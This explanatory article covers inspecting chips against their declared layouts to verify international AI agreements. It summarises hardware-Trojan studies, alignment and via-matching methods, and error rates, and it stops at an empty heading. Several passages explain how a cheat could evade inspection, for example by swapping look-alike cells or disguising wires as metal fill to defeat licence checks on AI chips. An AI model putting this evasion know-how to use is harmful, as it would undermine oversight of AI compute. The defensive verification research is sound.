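# Checking fabricated chips against their declared layouts

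## What does it mean to check a chip against its declared layout?

A computer chip is a thin rectangle of silicon that carries transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, and the metal wiring that joins them into circuits. Before a factory (or fab) can make a chip, the designer has to supply a layout file, which is a drawing of every shape on every layer. When a maker registers all or part of this file as the description of a product, it becomes the product's declared layout. To check a chip against it, an inspector opens a finished chip, images the shapes inside with an electron microscope, and looks for differences between the images and the drawing. If no file is available, the inspector can sometimes use a trusted physical chip, known as a golden chip, as the reference.

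The semiconductor industry has established methods for taking chips apart, which it uses to trace failures and in intellectual property lawsuits, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Security researchers use similar methods to look for hardware Trojans, which are deliberate, hidden changes to a chip's circuitry, such as a kill switch or a circuit that leaks information. Electrical tests are poor at detecting Trojans, because a Trojan may lie idle until a rare signal triggers it. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes imaging the layout as the most direct and exhaustive way to detect tampering, since the image does not depend on what triggers the Trojan.

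### From a design to a die

Engineers write a description of what a chip's circuit should do in a hardware description language, and software translates it into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Other software then positions the components and draws the wires, producing the layout file, usually in the GDSII or OASIS format. A mask maker uses this file to make a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. The fab projects the patterns one after another onto a silicon wafer, adding or removing material each time, until the wafer holds a grid of identical circuits. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, which are individual chips before packaging.

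A die's transistors lie in the surface of the silicon, at the bottom of a stack of metal wiring layers. Short metal plugs called contacts connect the transistors to the first metal layer, and vertical connections called vias connect the metal layers to each other. Researchers who image chips often call the contacts vias as well. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for a modern chip. An inspector can image the transistors without stripping the layers above them. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study of Trojan detection on four real chips. They removed the silicon underneath the transistors and imaged them from behind with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which scans a surface point by point with an electron beam. A backside image shows which transistors the die has and where they sit, but checking the wiring above them takes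 separate work.

Designers usually build digital circuits from standard cells, which are ready-made drawings of small circuits such as logic gates, instead of drawing each transistor. A cell library is the set of standard cells available for one manufacturing process. A NAND gate, for example, has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1. In CMOS, the usual technology for digital chips, it needs four transistors. The library usually holds several NAND cells that differ in how strongly they drive the next circuit. One line of a netlist might specify that NAND gate 4,117 takes signals a and b and feeds signal c. If the netlist has ten thousand NAND gates of one type, the layout file can store the drawing once with ten thousand positions, and the finished die will show ten thousand nearly identical patches. Filler cells, which contain no logic, close the gaps between working cells.

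The digital part of a die is therefore a tiling of a few types of cell, each on the order of a micron across. The cells shrink with each process node, a manufacturing generation named for a nominal length that no longer matches the size of any one feature. In the region that Puschner and colleagues examined on their 90 nm chip, 453,850 cells cover 2.09 square millimetres, or about 4.6 square microns each. On their 28 nm chip, 1,467,851 cells cover 0.96 square millimetres, or about 0.66 square microns each. This regularity makes inspection much easier, because the file specifies a type of cell at every position and the inspector only has to check whether the silicon matches it.

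### Why a party to an AI agreement would want the check

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would control the specialised chips that train and run large models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Six would track chip production, and three would send inspectors into fabs. The inspectors would have few fabs to visit, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Suppose that fabs must declare what they make, and that an inspector may take dies away for imaging.

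The simplest use of the check is to confirm that a die is the product named on the declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty under which monitors would track new AI chips from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. The draft defines advanced chips as those made at the 28 nm node or beyond, and advanced chips other than AI chips could move freely between member states. A fab that meant to supply a hidden data centre would therefore have good reason to declare its AI chips as something else.

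Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a chip's function and capabilities from its outward features. They also argue that today's AI chips are easy to distinguish from, say, smartphone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication components. On a bare die, only the matrix components help, because manufacturers add the memory as separate dies during packaging.

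The same draft would restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, so an inspector might also want to know whether a fab has enlarged a familiar product without declaring it. Baker and colleagues add that a designer could state false specifications. An inspector could work out from scans how many operations a chip performs per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed by other means.

Some proposals also require particular circuits on or beside the AI chip, so an inspector has to confirm that these are present and unaltered. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", an auxiliary processor that encrypts and authenticates data from the AI chip so that the owner can prove claims about how the chip was used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*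 (2025) considers an agreement in which states add this hardware to at least a significant fraction of their data-centre AI chips. Rival states would all have to trust the guarantee processor, whoever made it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the processor's design so that outsiders could analyse it and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

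A rival scheme, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes to Petrie, spreads the security across the AI chip. Thousands of small blocks each verify a licence and control a piece of essential logic. This redundancy is a strength, but no single tamper-proof boundary protects the blocks. An inspector could hope to image all of a guarantee processor, which is separate from the AI chip and presumably much smaller, but Petrie's blocks are scattered over a large die. They keep their public keys in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the fab fixes in the drawn shapes, so someone could forge a key by altering a handful of shapes.

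The proposals are brief on how an inspection would run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that international inspectors evaluate chip designs for backdoors, then confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips implement the intended design. Because designs are valuable secrets, a few experts from each country might do the work under strong information security. The proposal is a single paragraph with a short note, and it doesn't specify how many chips inspectors must check or how small a discrepancy they must catch.

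Baker and colleagues propose delayering a random sample of chips, which means removing each chip's layers one by one and scanning each in turn. This could be slow, so they suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, working on several sampled chips at once, scanning with multiple electron beams, or scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. They still consider delayering and scanning technically ambitious.

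### The match and the design

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking whether the silicon matches the claimed layout and checking whether the layout does what its owner says, with nothing hidden in it. Discussions of "verifying a chip" tend to conflate the two.

If a designer hides a backdoor in a circuit and includes it in the declared layout, every die made to that layout will pass even a flawless comparison. If the designer is honest but someone at the fab adds a few gates, engineers can find the change only by examining the silicon, because the layout file doesn't contain it.

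Research on Trojans mostly concerns dishonest fabs. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is benign and that the threat comes from outsourced manufacturing and transport. That assumption is sensible for a company that designs its own chips and pays another company to make them. It fails under a treaty, where, as Baker and colleagues stress, designers, manufacturers and users may all collude against the inspector on their government's orders.

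Inspectors who distrust the designer have to examine the layout too. They can use circuit extraction, which means rebuilding a netlist from the shapes in the layout and comparing it with the netlist that the owner claims. Or they can rerun the design software, from the hardware description to the finished layout, and check whether the result matches. It may not, because the software does not always produce the same result twice. Rerunning it also takes a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues quote an Amazon Web Services figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design. Even a layout that matches its netlist may contain a backdoor that the designer put in the netlist, so someone has to review the design itself. Baker and colleagues list "hardware design attestation", deciding whether a scanned layout and a hardware description match, as an open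 research problem.

Checking the match is useful even while that problem stays open. A declared layout doesn't change, so experts can study it for as long as they need. What they learn about it also holds for any sampled die that matches it. Without the check, they can't know whether their findings apply to the chips the fab made.

How closely inspectors must study the layout depends on what they want to know. Recognising the main blocks may be enough to confirm that a product is a smartphone processor. Checking a security block requires much closer study. Baker and colleagues warn that such a block could be a decoy, physically present but not functionally part of the rest of the chip. An inspector who scanned only that block would find a perfect match and miss the fraud. According to the same paper, leading AI chips, including NVIDIA's, currently have no dedicated hardware security module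 to scan.

### How large is the difference?

A die can differ from its declared layout greatly or only slightly, and a method that can detect the wrong product may be unable to detect a single wrong gate. The table lists differences from large to small.

| Difference | What is on the die | How a cheat might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Different product | Another arrangement of blocks across the whole die | The fab declares a smartphone processor and makes an AI chip |
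| Added or enlarged block | A region of many cells, or a memory array, that the layout lacks or draws smaller | Extra matrix-multiplication units raise the chip's performance |
| Added cell | A logic cell where the layout has filler | A few extra gates leak a secret key |
| Replaced cell | One logic cell in the place of another | A NOR gate stands in for a NAND gate |
| No drawn shape altered | Every outline as drawn, but different electrical behaviour | A transistor with the wrong doping never switches |

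Doping, in the last row, is the addition of trace elements to control how the silicon conducts electricity. The same scale applies to missing parts. A missing security block is a block-sized difference, and filler in place of a logic cell is a one-cell difference.

An added cell appears where the layout shows no logic, so it is easier to notice than a replaced cell, which sits where the inspector expects one. Puschner and colleagues found that replaced cells become harder to detect as chip features get smaller. A replacement can be as small a change as swapping a two-input NAND gate for a two-input NOR gate. Both have four transistors, and their outputs differ only when the two inputs differ, so the swap gives the wrong output for two of the four possible input combinations. On the 28 nm chip, it would affect one cell in about 1.5 million.

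A cut or rerouted wire is about as small a change as a replaced cell, but it lies in the metal layers, so a backside image of the transistors does not show it. An inspector who relies on backside images alone has checked which gates the die contains but not how they connect.

An inspector who only wants to know what product a fab is making can concentrate on the top two rows, because changing a few gates will not turn a smartphone processor into an AI chip. Security circuits are vulnerable to changes in every row. For example, replacing one gate at the output of a licence check could turn every refusal into an approval. Under Petrie's scheme, a cheat would have to repeat the change in a large share of the thousands of blocks, and the inspector would need to find only one of them. But in a guarantee processor, the whole fraud could be a single cell, so an inspector who skipped any part of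 the chip could miss it.

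## How is an image of a die compared with a layout file?

To find one wrong cell among a million, an inspector has to know where each cell of the layout should appear in the images. On the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined, the average cell is about 0.8 microns across, and the region they searched is about a millimetre wide. A scale error of one part in 2,500 would put the layout half a cell out of place by the far edge, and the inspector would be comparing each drawing with pieces of two different cells. The inspector therefore aligns the images with the layout before comparing individual cells.

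Their method is easy to follow because they published their data and code. The images and cut-down design files are in the dataset *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, which in full takes up about 320 gigabytes for four small chips. Anyone can rerun the comparison with the team's code, *ChipSuite*, which is on its GitHub account, emsec.

### Lining up the images with the layout

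An SEM captures only a small part of a die at a time, so the operator images the die as a grid of overlapping tiles. Stitching software then uses the overlaps to place each tile in one large picture. According to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, the software first positions each tile against its neighbours, then adjusts many tiles together because the local fits are imperfect. Puschner and colleagues used an existing stitching program called MIST.

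The code then reads the cell positions from the GDSII file. It records each placed cell's label and bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the cell. If the label contains "FILL", the code treats the cell as filler. The later tests do not use the shapes inside the box.

A picture taken from the back of the die is a mirror image of the layout, which shows the chip from the front. The die may also lie at a different angle under the microscope. In Puschner and colleagues' example, the stitched image is flipped horizontally and turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. Filler cells look darker than working cells, so patches of filler form a pattern that a person can recognise in both the image and a plot of the layout.

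Scaling, shifting and rotating the drawing still did not make it fit. Stitching errors had left the large picture slightly trapezoidal, and none of those operations turns a rectangle into a trapezoid. The team therefore used a perspective transform, the operation that straightens a photograph of a page taken at an angle. It sends a point (x, y) in the layout to a point (x′, y′) in the image:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

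y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The letters a to h are constants. The operator finds the four corners of the chip in the images and enters their coordinates. Each corner gives two equations, so four corners determine all eight constants.

Even then, some boxes sit slightly off their cells because stitching errors vary from place to place. Following emsec's instructions, the operator checks about every fifth tile, measures the offset between box and cell, and enters it in a table. The code interpolates between these entries, then cuts out the image under each box to produce one small picture per cell, with its label from the layout.

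### Testing the cells

Puschner and colleagues ran one test on the filler positions and another on the working cells. Only working cells have vias, which appear as bright dots in the image, so bright dots in a filler position suggest that someone has added logic there.

To find the dots, the code suppresses noise, discards everything below a brightness threshold and looks for round spots of the right size. It then checks that each spot has enough contrast and compares its shading with that of a typical via. It also trims the edges of each picture to exclude vias from adjacent cells. The operator has to tune the threshold and the trimming for each chip. The emsec instructions suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it until few false alarms remain, and they advise against spending more than a day on tuning.

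The test on working cells checks whether each cell matches its label. The code takes one cell with a given label as the reference and compares every other cell with that label against it. It uses template matching, which slides one picture over the other and measures how well the light and dark areas line up at the best position. The code flags cells that match poorly as possibly modified, and a person looks at the picture to decide.

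Template matching has difficulty distinguishing types of cell that look alike. A NAND and a NOR of the same size may share most of their background, so a few differently placed vias have little effect on the overall match. For such cases, the team's code also runs the via detector on both pictures to produce masks that show only the vias. It then matches the masks, so the shared background doesn't affect the result.

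The comparison depends on clean images. Dust and debris alone caused false alarms on 161 of the 3.4 million cells across the four chips.

### Comparing the positions of vias

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reworked the comparison using the same images. They criticized the earlier method for using the first copy of each cell type that the code came across as the reference, because a speck of dust on that copy could affect every comparison. They also objected that the pass mark had to suit the particular set of images. Their method reduces each cell to a set of points, one for each via, and builds the reference from many copies.

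On three of the chips, a simple brightness threshold was enough to find the vias. The 28 nm images were noisier, so the team used persistence analysis, which treats the image as a landscape where brighter pixels stand higher. The software floods this landscape and then slowly drains it. Peaks emerge as islands, which merge as the water falls. A via is a steep peak that stays separate for a long time, whereas noise produces small bumps that soon merge with their surroundings. The software keeps the long-lived islands and needs no fixed threshold.

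To build the reference for a cell type, the software picks 50 copies at random and turns them to the same orientation. It then aligns them in pairs. For each pair, it tries every shift that places a via of one copy on a via of the other, and keeps the shift that matches the most vias. Two vias match if they are less than half the chip's minimum feature spacing apart.

The software then keeps only the vias that appear in most of the 50 copies. If an imaging flaw produces a false via at the same spot in a fifth of all copies, and the copies are independent, the chance that it appears in more than half of a sample of 50 is about one in two million. A clustering algorithm finds the average position of each remaining via, and a person checks the result against real cells. Fewer than 10% of the references needed correcting.

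The software finds the best alignment of two cell types, then calculates their similarity as the number of matched vias divided by the total number of vias. Scores range from 0 for patterns with nothing in common to 1 for identical patterns. Dorschel and colleagues illustrate this with OR2-D0 and OR2-D1, two versions of a two-input OR gate. Of 16 vias in total, 12 match, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75. Two of the other four are present only in OR2-D1, and the remaining two, one from each cell, are near each other but too far apart to count as a match.

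To check a cell on the die, the software compares its vias with the reference for its label and with the references for other types of similar size. It raises an alarm only if another type fits clearly better than the label. This tolerates errors in the image better than a fixed pass mark. If dust adds a false via to a genuine NAND, its score against the NAND reference falls, but so does its score against the NOR reference, and NAND remains the best fit. If a cell labelled NAND is actually a NOR, it fits the NOR reference better.

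Dorschel and colleagues also give a statistical argument for this rule. Let p be the chance that a via in the image has a partner in the reference, and q the chance of a mismatch. If vias are independent, the likelihood of seeing a given picture from a given cell type is proportional to

p^(number of matched vias) × q^(number of unmatched vias)

The likelihoods of two types can then be compared by taking the difference between their scores, called the separation margin. For a choice between two known types, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other rule based on the same vias would miss fewer swaps at the same rate of false alarms. The independence assumption is convenient but not quite realistic, since one piece of debris can hide several vias at once. The team recommends ranking cells by their separation margin and having a person inspect them, starting with the worst, for as long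 as the budget allows.

The method needs enough vias per cell and enough copies of each cell type. Some types are very rare, such as a buffer that occurs only once on the 28 nm chip. A person has to check the references for these types, though there are few cells to look at. If two types have the same via pattern, the method can't tell them apart.

Template matching is still useful as a second check. Bright flaws in an image can look like vias, which causes errors in the via-position method. Template matching handles these flaws better, but uneven lighting and stitching seams cause errors in it. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods. The extra computing is modest. On a laptop, finding the vias took 20 hours for the 28 nm chip and at most two and a half hours for each of the others. Manual review took two to four hours per chip.

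Both teams mainly compare cells on a die with other cells on the same die. This works well against someone who changes a few cells, because the untouched copies show what the cell should look like. It works less well against a fab that changes every copy of a type, because the reference would contain the change too. In the extreme case of a type with a single copy, template matching would compare the cell with itself. An inspector can deal with this by checking each reference once against the drawing in the cell library, which usually contains only hundreds of types. Dorschel and colleagues note that their score works equally well with references taken from the drawings. But the inspector then needs the drawings, or at least the via positions.

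### Imaging the wiring as well

To check how the cells connect, an inspector has to image the metal layers too. Karadağ and colleagues describe how to recover a netlist from a chip. The laboratory often cuts through one die first to learn the thickness and material of each layer. It then strips other dies layer by layer, using etching, polishing or ion bombardment. The operator has to keep the surface flat and stop before damaging the next layer. The laboratory images each layer and stitches the images together, and software then aligns the layers using anchor points that appear in adjacent ones.

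The next step is segmentation, in which software identifies what each part of an image shows. According to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026), the software has to distinguish doped regions, transistor gates, contacts and vias, and metal wires. This produces a set of outlines for each layer, much like those in a layout file but traced from images of the silicon. The inspector can compare these outlines with the declared layout in two ways.

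One option is to compare shapes, using software to lay the recovered outlines over the declared ones and report where they differ. *Verification of Physical Chip Layouts Using GDSII Design Data* presents an algorithm for this task, and *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* measures the error between a recovered layout and the design file as a single figure of merit. A shape comparison gives the location and layer of each difference, so a person can easily follow up.

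The alternative is to compare connections. Software traces every wire and via to see which cells they join, and records the connections in a netlist. Chip designers run a similar check, called layout versus schematic, on their own drawings before manufacture. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026), which deals with superconducting chips, describes how the check extracts a netlist from the layout and compares it with the reference netlist node by node and device by device. Comparing netlists reveals a wire that now ends at a different gate, but not one that has shifted sideways and still joins the same points. Without a reference netlist, someone has to work out what the recovered circuit does, which is much harder.

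Standard design tools need some adapting for this comparison. In *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, Harris, Larson and colleagues point out that these tools are built for layouts that contain transistors, while the layouts they derived from microscope images contained only metal. They extended the commercial tools with three connectivity measures that work on metal layers alone. An inspector who has imaged only some of the layers would need similar measures.

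### SAMSEM and the problem of small errors

Tracing bright wires on a dark background is difficult because wires differ in shape and material between chips, and even between the layers of one chip, and look different under different microscopes. A program tuned for one layer often fails on another, so laboratories have had to label sample images by hand and retrain or retune the program for each new chip. An inspector who receives a new product every few months would want to avoid that work.

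Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *SAMSEM*, tried to build a model that works on chips it was not trained on. They started from Segment Anything Model 2, a general image model from Meta, which made 75.6 errors per hundred wires on chip images without further training. They trained it further on hand-checked images from a collection covering 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with feature sizes from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. The work covers only wires, because the team considers vias easy enough to find by other means.

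The Meta model accepts images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but microscope images are often at least 10,000 pixels wide. Shrinking such an image can make neighbouring wires merge. Cutting it into small patches preserves the detail, but a patch that shows only background, or only part of a very wide wire, gives the model little context, and its output may include wires that don't exist or label background as metal. SAMSEM therefore uses two versions of the model, one to segment the whole image, shrunk to fit, and the other to segment patches of 512 by 512 pixels, enlarged to fit. For each patch, a simple program picks the better result, partly by counting specks too small to be real wires. If both results contain many specks, the program flags the patch for a person to inspect.

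Gehrmann and colleagues also added a training penalty based on topology, the way in which shapes connect. A model can label almost every pixel correctly and still get the circuit wrong, because a false bridge a few pixels wide joins two wires. The penalty is based on comparing the separate pieces and the holes in the model's output with those in the correct answer, so a false bridge is penalized more than a slightly ragged edge.

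The table gives the result as the number of electrical mistakes per hundred wires, counting wires that were broken, joined, invented or missed.

| Images used for testing | SAMSEM | Best other method they tested |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the seven chips used in training | 0.72 | 4.44 |
| Seven chips not used in training | 5.53 | 22.25 |
| New images from all 14 chips, after training on all 14 | 0.62 | Not tested |

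On the seven familiar chips, SAMSEM made 263 mistakes on 36,413 wires. Of these, 92 came from one image whose hand-made reference was slightly misaligned, so the model's real error rate is probably lower. U-Net, the next best model in that test, made 1,618 mistakes even though it labelled 96.6% of pixels correctly, close to SAMSEM's 97.2%. Pixel accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the recovered circuit is right.

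The topology penalty was less helpful on unfamiliar chips, where a version trained without it made slightly fewer mistakes, 5.21 per hundred wires. Many of the failures came from poor samples. Some vias had dark halos that hid the wire beneath, others had come loose during preparation, and in places the delayering had removed a wire and left only its outline. Performance on unfamiliar chips improved with each chip the team added to the training set and showed no sign of levelling off. An inspector could therefore expect better results after training on earlier chips from the same fab.

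Small error rates add up because a signal usually travels through several pieces of wire on different layers. If a connection uses ten pieces and errors are independent, an error rate of 0.62% would leave a mistake in about 6% of connections. At the 5.53% rate for unfamiliar chips, it would be about 43%. Real errors cluster in bad images, so these figures are only a rough guide.

One mistake can also affect many gates. In the earlier example of a NAND gate with inputs a and b, if the software wrongly joins the two input wires, the gate appears to receive the same signal on both inputs and behave like an inverter. Every other gate that uses a or b also appears to receive the merged signal. A false break leaves all the gates beyond it without an input. Either error would mislead someone trying to understand the circuit from the netlist alone.

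Some errors are easy to spot. When two wires merge, two gates may appear to drive the same wire, which ordinary logic avoids. Software can also flag wires that are narrower or closer together than the manufacturing rules allow. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that some errors may take less effort to correct in the netlist than in the images, but they expect that manual correction will still be necessary. They also report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because a mistake in preparing a die cannot be undone.

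An inspector with a declared layout has a much easier job than someone without one, because each mismatch has a location. A person can return to the original image, or look at another die, to see whether the wire is really broken. The difficulty is that any real alteration would be listed among many mistakes made in reading the image. SAMSEM's final test produced 119 mistakes among 19,088 wires. At that rate, a layer with a million wires would produce about 6,200.

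### Why an honest chip never equals its file

Even perfect images would not match the declared layout exactly, because fabs change the drawing for good reasons. *Steps in Physical Design* (Lienig and Scheible, 2020) places layout post-processing after verification, so the mask maker may receive a different drawing from the one the designers checked.

Some of the changes add or remove metal. A fab polishes each layer flat before building the next, and crowded areas wear down at a different rate from empty ones. To even this out, the fab puts small, unconnected pieces of metal, called fill, in the empty areas and cuts slots, sometimes called "cheese", in very wide wires. Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, name both as harmless changes that a comparison must be able to ignore. Metal fill is different from filler cells, which sit among the transistors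 and already appear in the layout.

Other changes compensate for the limits of printing, because light can't reproduce the drawn shapes exactly. Corners come out round, the ends of lines fall short, and a line's width depends on what lies next to it. Fabs counter this by distorting the shapes on the mask, a step called optical proximity correction. They may add small tabs at corners, or place thin bars, too fine to print, beside an isolated line to sharpen it. As a result, the silicon resembles the designer's drawing more closely than the mask does, and the drawing is the better reference for an inspector. Some processes also print the whole design slightly smaller than drawn.

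The cell tests need no extra steps to handle most of these differences. Fill and slots in the metal do not show in a backside image. Rounded corners affect all copies of a cell in much the same way, and both teams compare copies with each other. The perspective transform corrects for any overall shrinkage because it stretches the layout to fit the corners of the real chip.

For the metal layers, the inspector has to set a tolerance for how far an edge can lie from the drawn one. It must be less than half the smallest gap between wires. Otherwise two neighbouring wires could both bulge until they touched, and each edge would still pass. Comparing connections instead of edges avoids much of the problem. A slot leaves a wire in one piece, and fill connects to nothing, so neither changes the netlist.

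Fill still needs checking, because a cheat could disguise a new wire as a row of fill pieces and join them up, or attach one piece to a signal. Software that ignores every shape missing from the layout would also ignore that wire. It should ignore an extra shape only after confirming that no via or neighbouring metal connects it to the circuit, which requires images of the via layers above and below.

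The maker therefore has to supply some information along with the layout. The inspector needs to know whether the file dates from before or after the fab's additions, and which physical layer each layer number in the file refers to. For a file from before the additions, the inspector also needs the rules for fill and slots, any overall shrinkage, and how far printed edges normally stray from drawn ones. The maker is the party under inspection and could exaggerate the normal variation so that a change falls within it. The inspector can test the claimed figures against ordinary parts of the die, where thousands of similar wires show how much the edges really vary. Declaring the layout as it stands after fill and slotting would remove much of the uncertainty, since every piece of metal on the die should then have a counterpart in the file.

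## How small a change have open tests caught?

In open tests, where researchers publish their images and data, inspectors have caught changes as small as one standard cell. Puschner and colleagues created 40 one-cell differences among the 3,410,580 cells of four chips, and their comparison found 37. The three it missed were all replaced cells at 28 nm, the most advanced node in the trial. Dorschel and colleagues later found those three in the same images with a better method. They also found pairs of cells that have different functions but look the same in the images.

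### How the trial worked

Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed the four chips during doctoral research at Ruhr University Bochum, and a fab had made them at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes. The team therefore had both the design files and the chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the researchers couldn't add Trojans to existing chips, so Moos edited the design files instead.

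For the comparison, editing the file is equivalent to editing the chip. If the die has a NAND gate and Moos changes its entry in the file to a NOR, the mismatch is the same as if the designer had specified a NOR and a dishonest fab had built a NAND. Moos can imitate an added cell by listing a working cell as filler in the file.

The researchers split into a red team, which made the changes, and a blue team, which looked for them. The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, each time swapping a cell for another of the same size. The blue team had the chips and the edited files but did not know where the changes were or what they looked like.

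Puschner and colleagues' results table lists four added and six replaced cells per chip, as does the record for the dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. An early slide in their presentation lists six added and four replaced, but it probably has the two numbers swapped.

The blue team imaged the transistor layer of each chip from the back. The picture of the 65 nm chip alone consists of 4,225 SEM images. The table shows what the team found.

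| Node | Cells | Area searched | Added cells found | False positives among filler cells | Replaced cells found | False positives among working cells | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 53 hours |
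| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 17 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 36 hours |

Imaging took about 146 hours in total, and the detection software ran for about 14. These figures leave out the time for preparing the dies and tuning the software.

### The misses and the false alarms

The blue team found all 16 added cells, with only 21 false alarms. Replaced cells were harder to find, as one would expect.

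Across all four chips, the software raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. Ruhr University Bochum attributes about 500 to the three older chips, but the team's table lists only 157 for those three, so the figure must refer to all four. Someone has to look at each flagged cell, which is manageable at these numbers. On the 28 nm chip, though, the reviewer had to reject more than a hundred unchanged cells for every replaced one.

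The number of false alarms did not rise steadily as the nodes got smaller. The 90 nm chip produced 136 and the 65 nm chip only six, so the condition of the sample and the quality of the images clearly matter. Dirt does more harm on small features. On the 28 nm chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum, one speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells. An inspector would then need a second die to check those cells, because its dust will almost certainly be somewhere else.

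The original team had two possible explanations for the misses at 28 nm: the images were poorer, and the cell library was larger and more complex, so more of its cells might look alike. If poor images caused the misses, better equipment should prevent them. Ruhr University Bochum mentions microscopes designed for imaging chips, clean rooms and machine learning as possible improvements. But if the cells look too similar, an inspector could miss the same changes even with the best microscope available. With only six replaced cells on each chip, the trial could not show which explanation was right.

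### Do the cells themselves look alike?

Dorschel and colleagues separated them by comparing cell types instead of individual cells. Noise and dust barely affect their references, so if two references look alike, it is because the library's designers drew those cell types alike.

The comparison covered only pairs of cell types that a cheat could usefully swap. The two cells had to have the same width, because a wider cell would run into its neighbour, and they had to perform different functions. Each pair's similarity score was the share of vias that matched.

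The table gives the results for each chip's library. The last column is the number of cells on the chip whose type belongs to an identical pair, summed from the team's counts for each type.

| Node | Mean similarity of all pairs | Score of the tenth most similar pair | Pairs with identical via patterns | Cells on the chip that belong to those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1 | 8,298 (1.8%) |
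| 65 nm | 0.373 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1 | 31 (0.003%) |
| 28 nm | 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 | 9,631 (0.7%) |

At every node, most pairs are easy to distinguish. On the three older chips, a little over a third of the vias match in an average pair. At 28 nm, half of them match, and ten pairs have a score of 0.99 or 1. Dorschel and colleagues suspect that designers have to use more regular patterns when they pack cells more tightly, and they predict that the problem will get worse at smaller nodes.

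Little evidence supports that prediction. The average hardly changes between 90 nm and 40 nm, so nearly all of the increase comes from one library at 28 nm. The number of identical pairs is also a poor guide to how much of a chip is exposed, because that depends on how often the designer used those cells. The 90 nm chip had only one identical pair, but it was the most exposed of the four because that pair consists of two very common gates.

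### Cells that do opposite jobs

Most of the look-alike cells are logical opposites. Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nm consist of an inverter, which swaps 0 and 1, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. XOR and XNOR are also the identical pair at 90 nm. The identical pair at 40 nm is a tie-high cell, which supplies a constant 1, and a tie-low cell, which supplies a constant 0.

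Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions". An XNOR in place of an XOR gives the wrong output for all four input combinations, while a NOR in place of a NAND does so for only two. Such swaps can matter for a chip's security. The team did not test whether electrical measurements would catch them, but expects that to be very difficult if an attacker chooses the swaps carefully.

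### How often would a swap go unnoticed?

A reference is cleaner than the image of any single cell, so Dorschel and colleagues also tested individual cells. For the ten most similar pairs of cell types on each chip, they compared every copy of one type with the reference for the other, as if someone had swapped the cells. They counted a miss whenever the software accepted a cell under the false label. Most pairs provided dozens to thousands of simulated swaps, compared with six per chip in the original trial.

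At 90 nm, the via-position method could not separate the identical XOR and XNOR gates, but it caught almost all the swaps in the other nine pairs. Template matching, which compares whole pictures, missed almost every swap in all ten pairs. However, Puschner and colleagues had earlier found all six replaced cells on this chip using template matching backed up by via masks.

The method probably caught all six swaps because the red team chose them at random, and most random pairs of cells look quite different. Only 1.8% of the cells on the 90 nm chip belong to the identical pair. Six random positions would miss those cells about nine times in ten, and a swap at one of them would escape detection only if the red team also happened to pick the matching cell as the replacement. The six out of six result is therefore a fair measure of how well the method catches accidental or careless changes. Someone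 who knows the library would choose pairs that look alike, and the method would have caught almost none of those swaps.

The other chips gave mixed results. At 40 nm, no method could distinguish the two tie cells. The via-position method did better than the older methods on all but one of the other pairs, though it did poorly on the eighth. At 28 nm, it missed a very high share of the swaps in the five identical pairs but was much more reliable from the sixth pair onward, even though those pairs score 0.99. The via masks failed on all ten pairs.

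The 65 nm library has no identical pairs, but the via-position method still missed about half the swaps in two of the ten pairs and up to about a fifth in the others, partly because of bright flaws in the images. Template matching worked better for two of the pairs because their cells have similar vias but clearly different patterns of trench isolation, the insulating material between transistors.

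### The original test again

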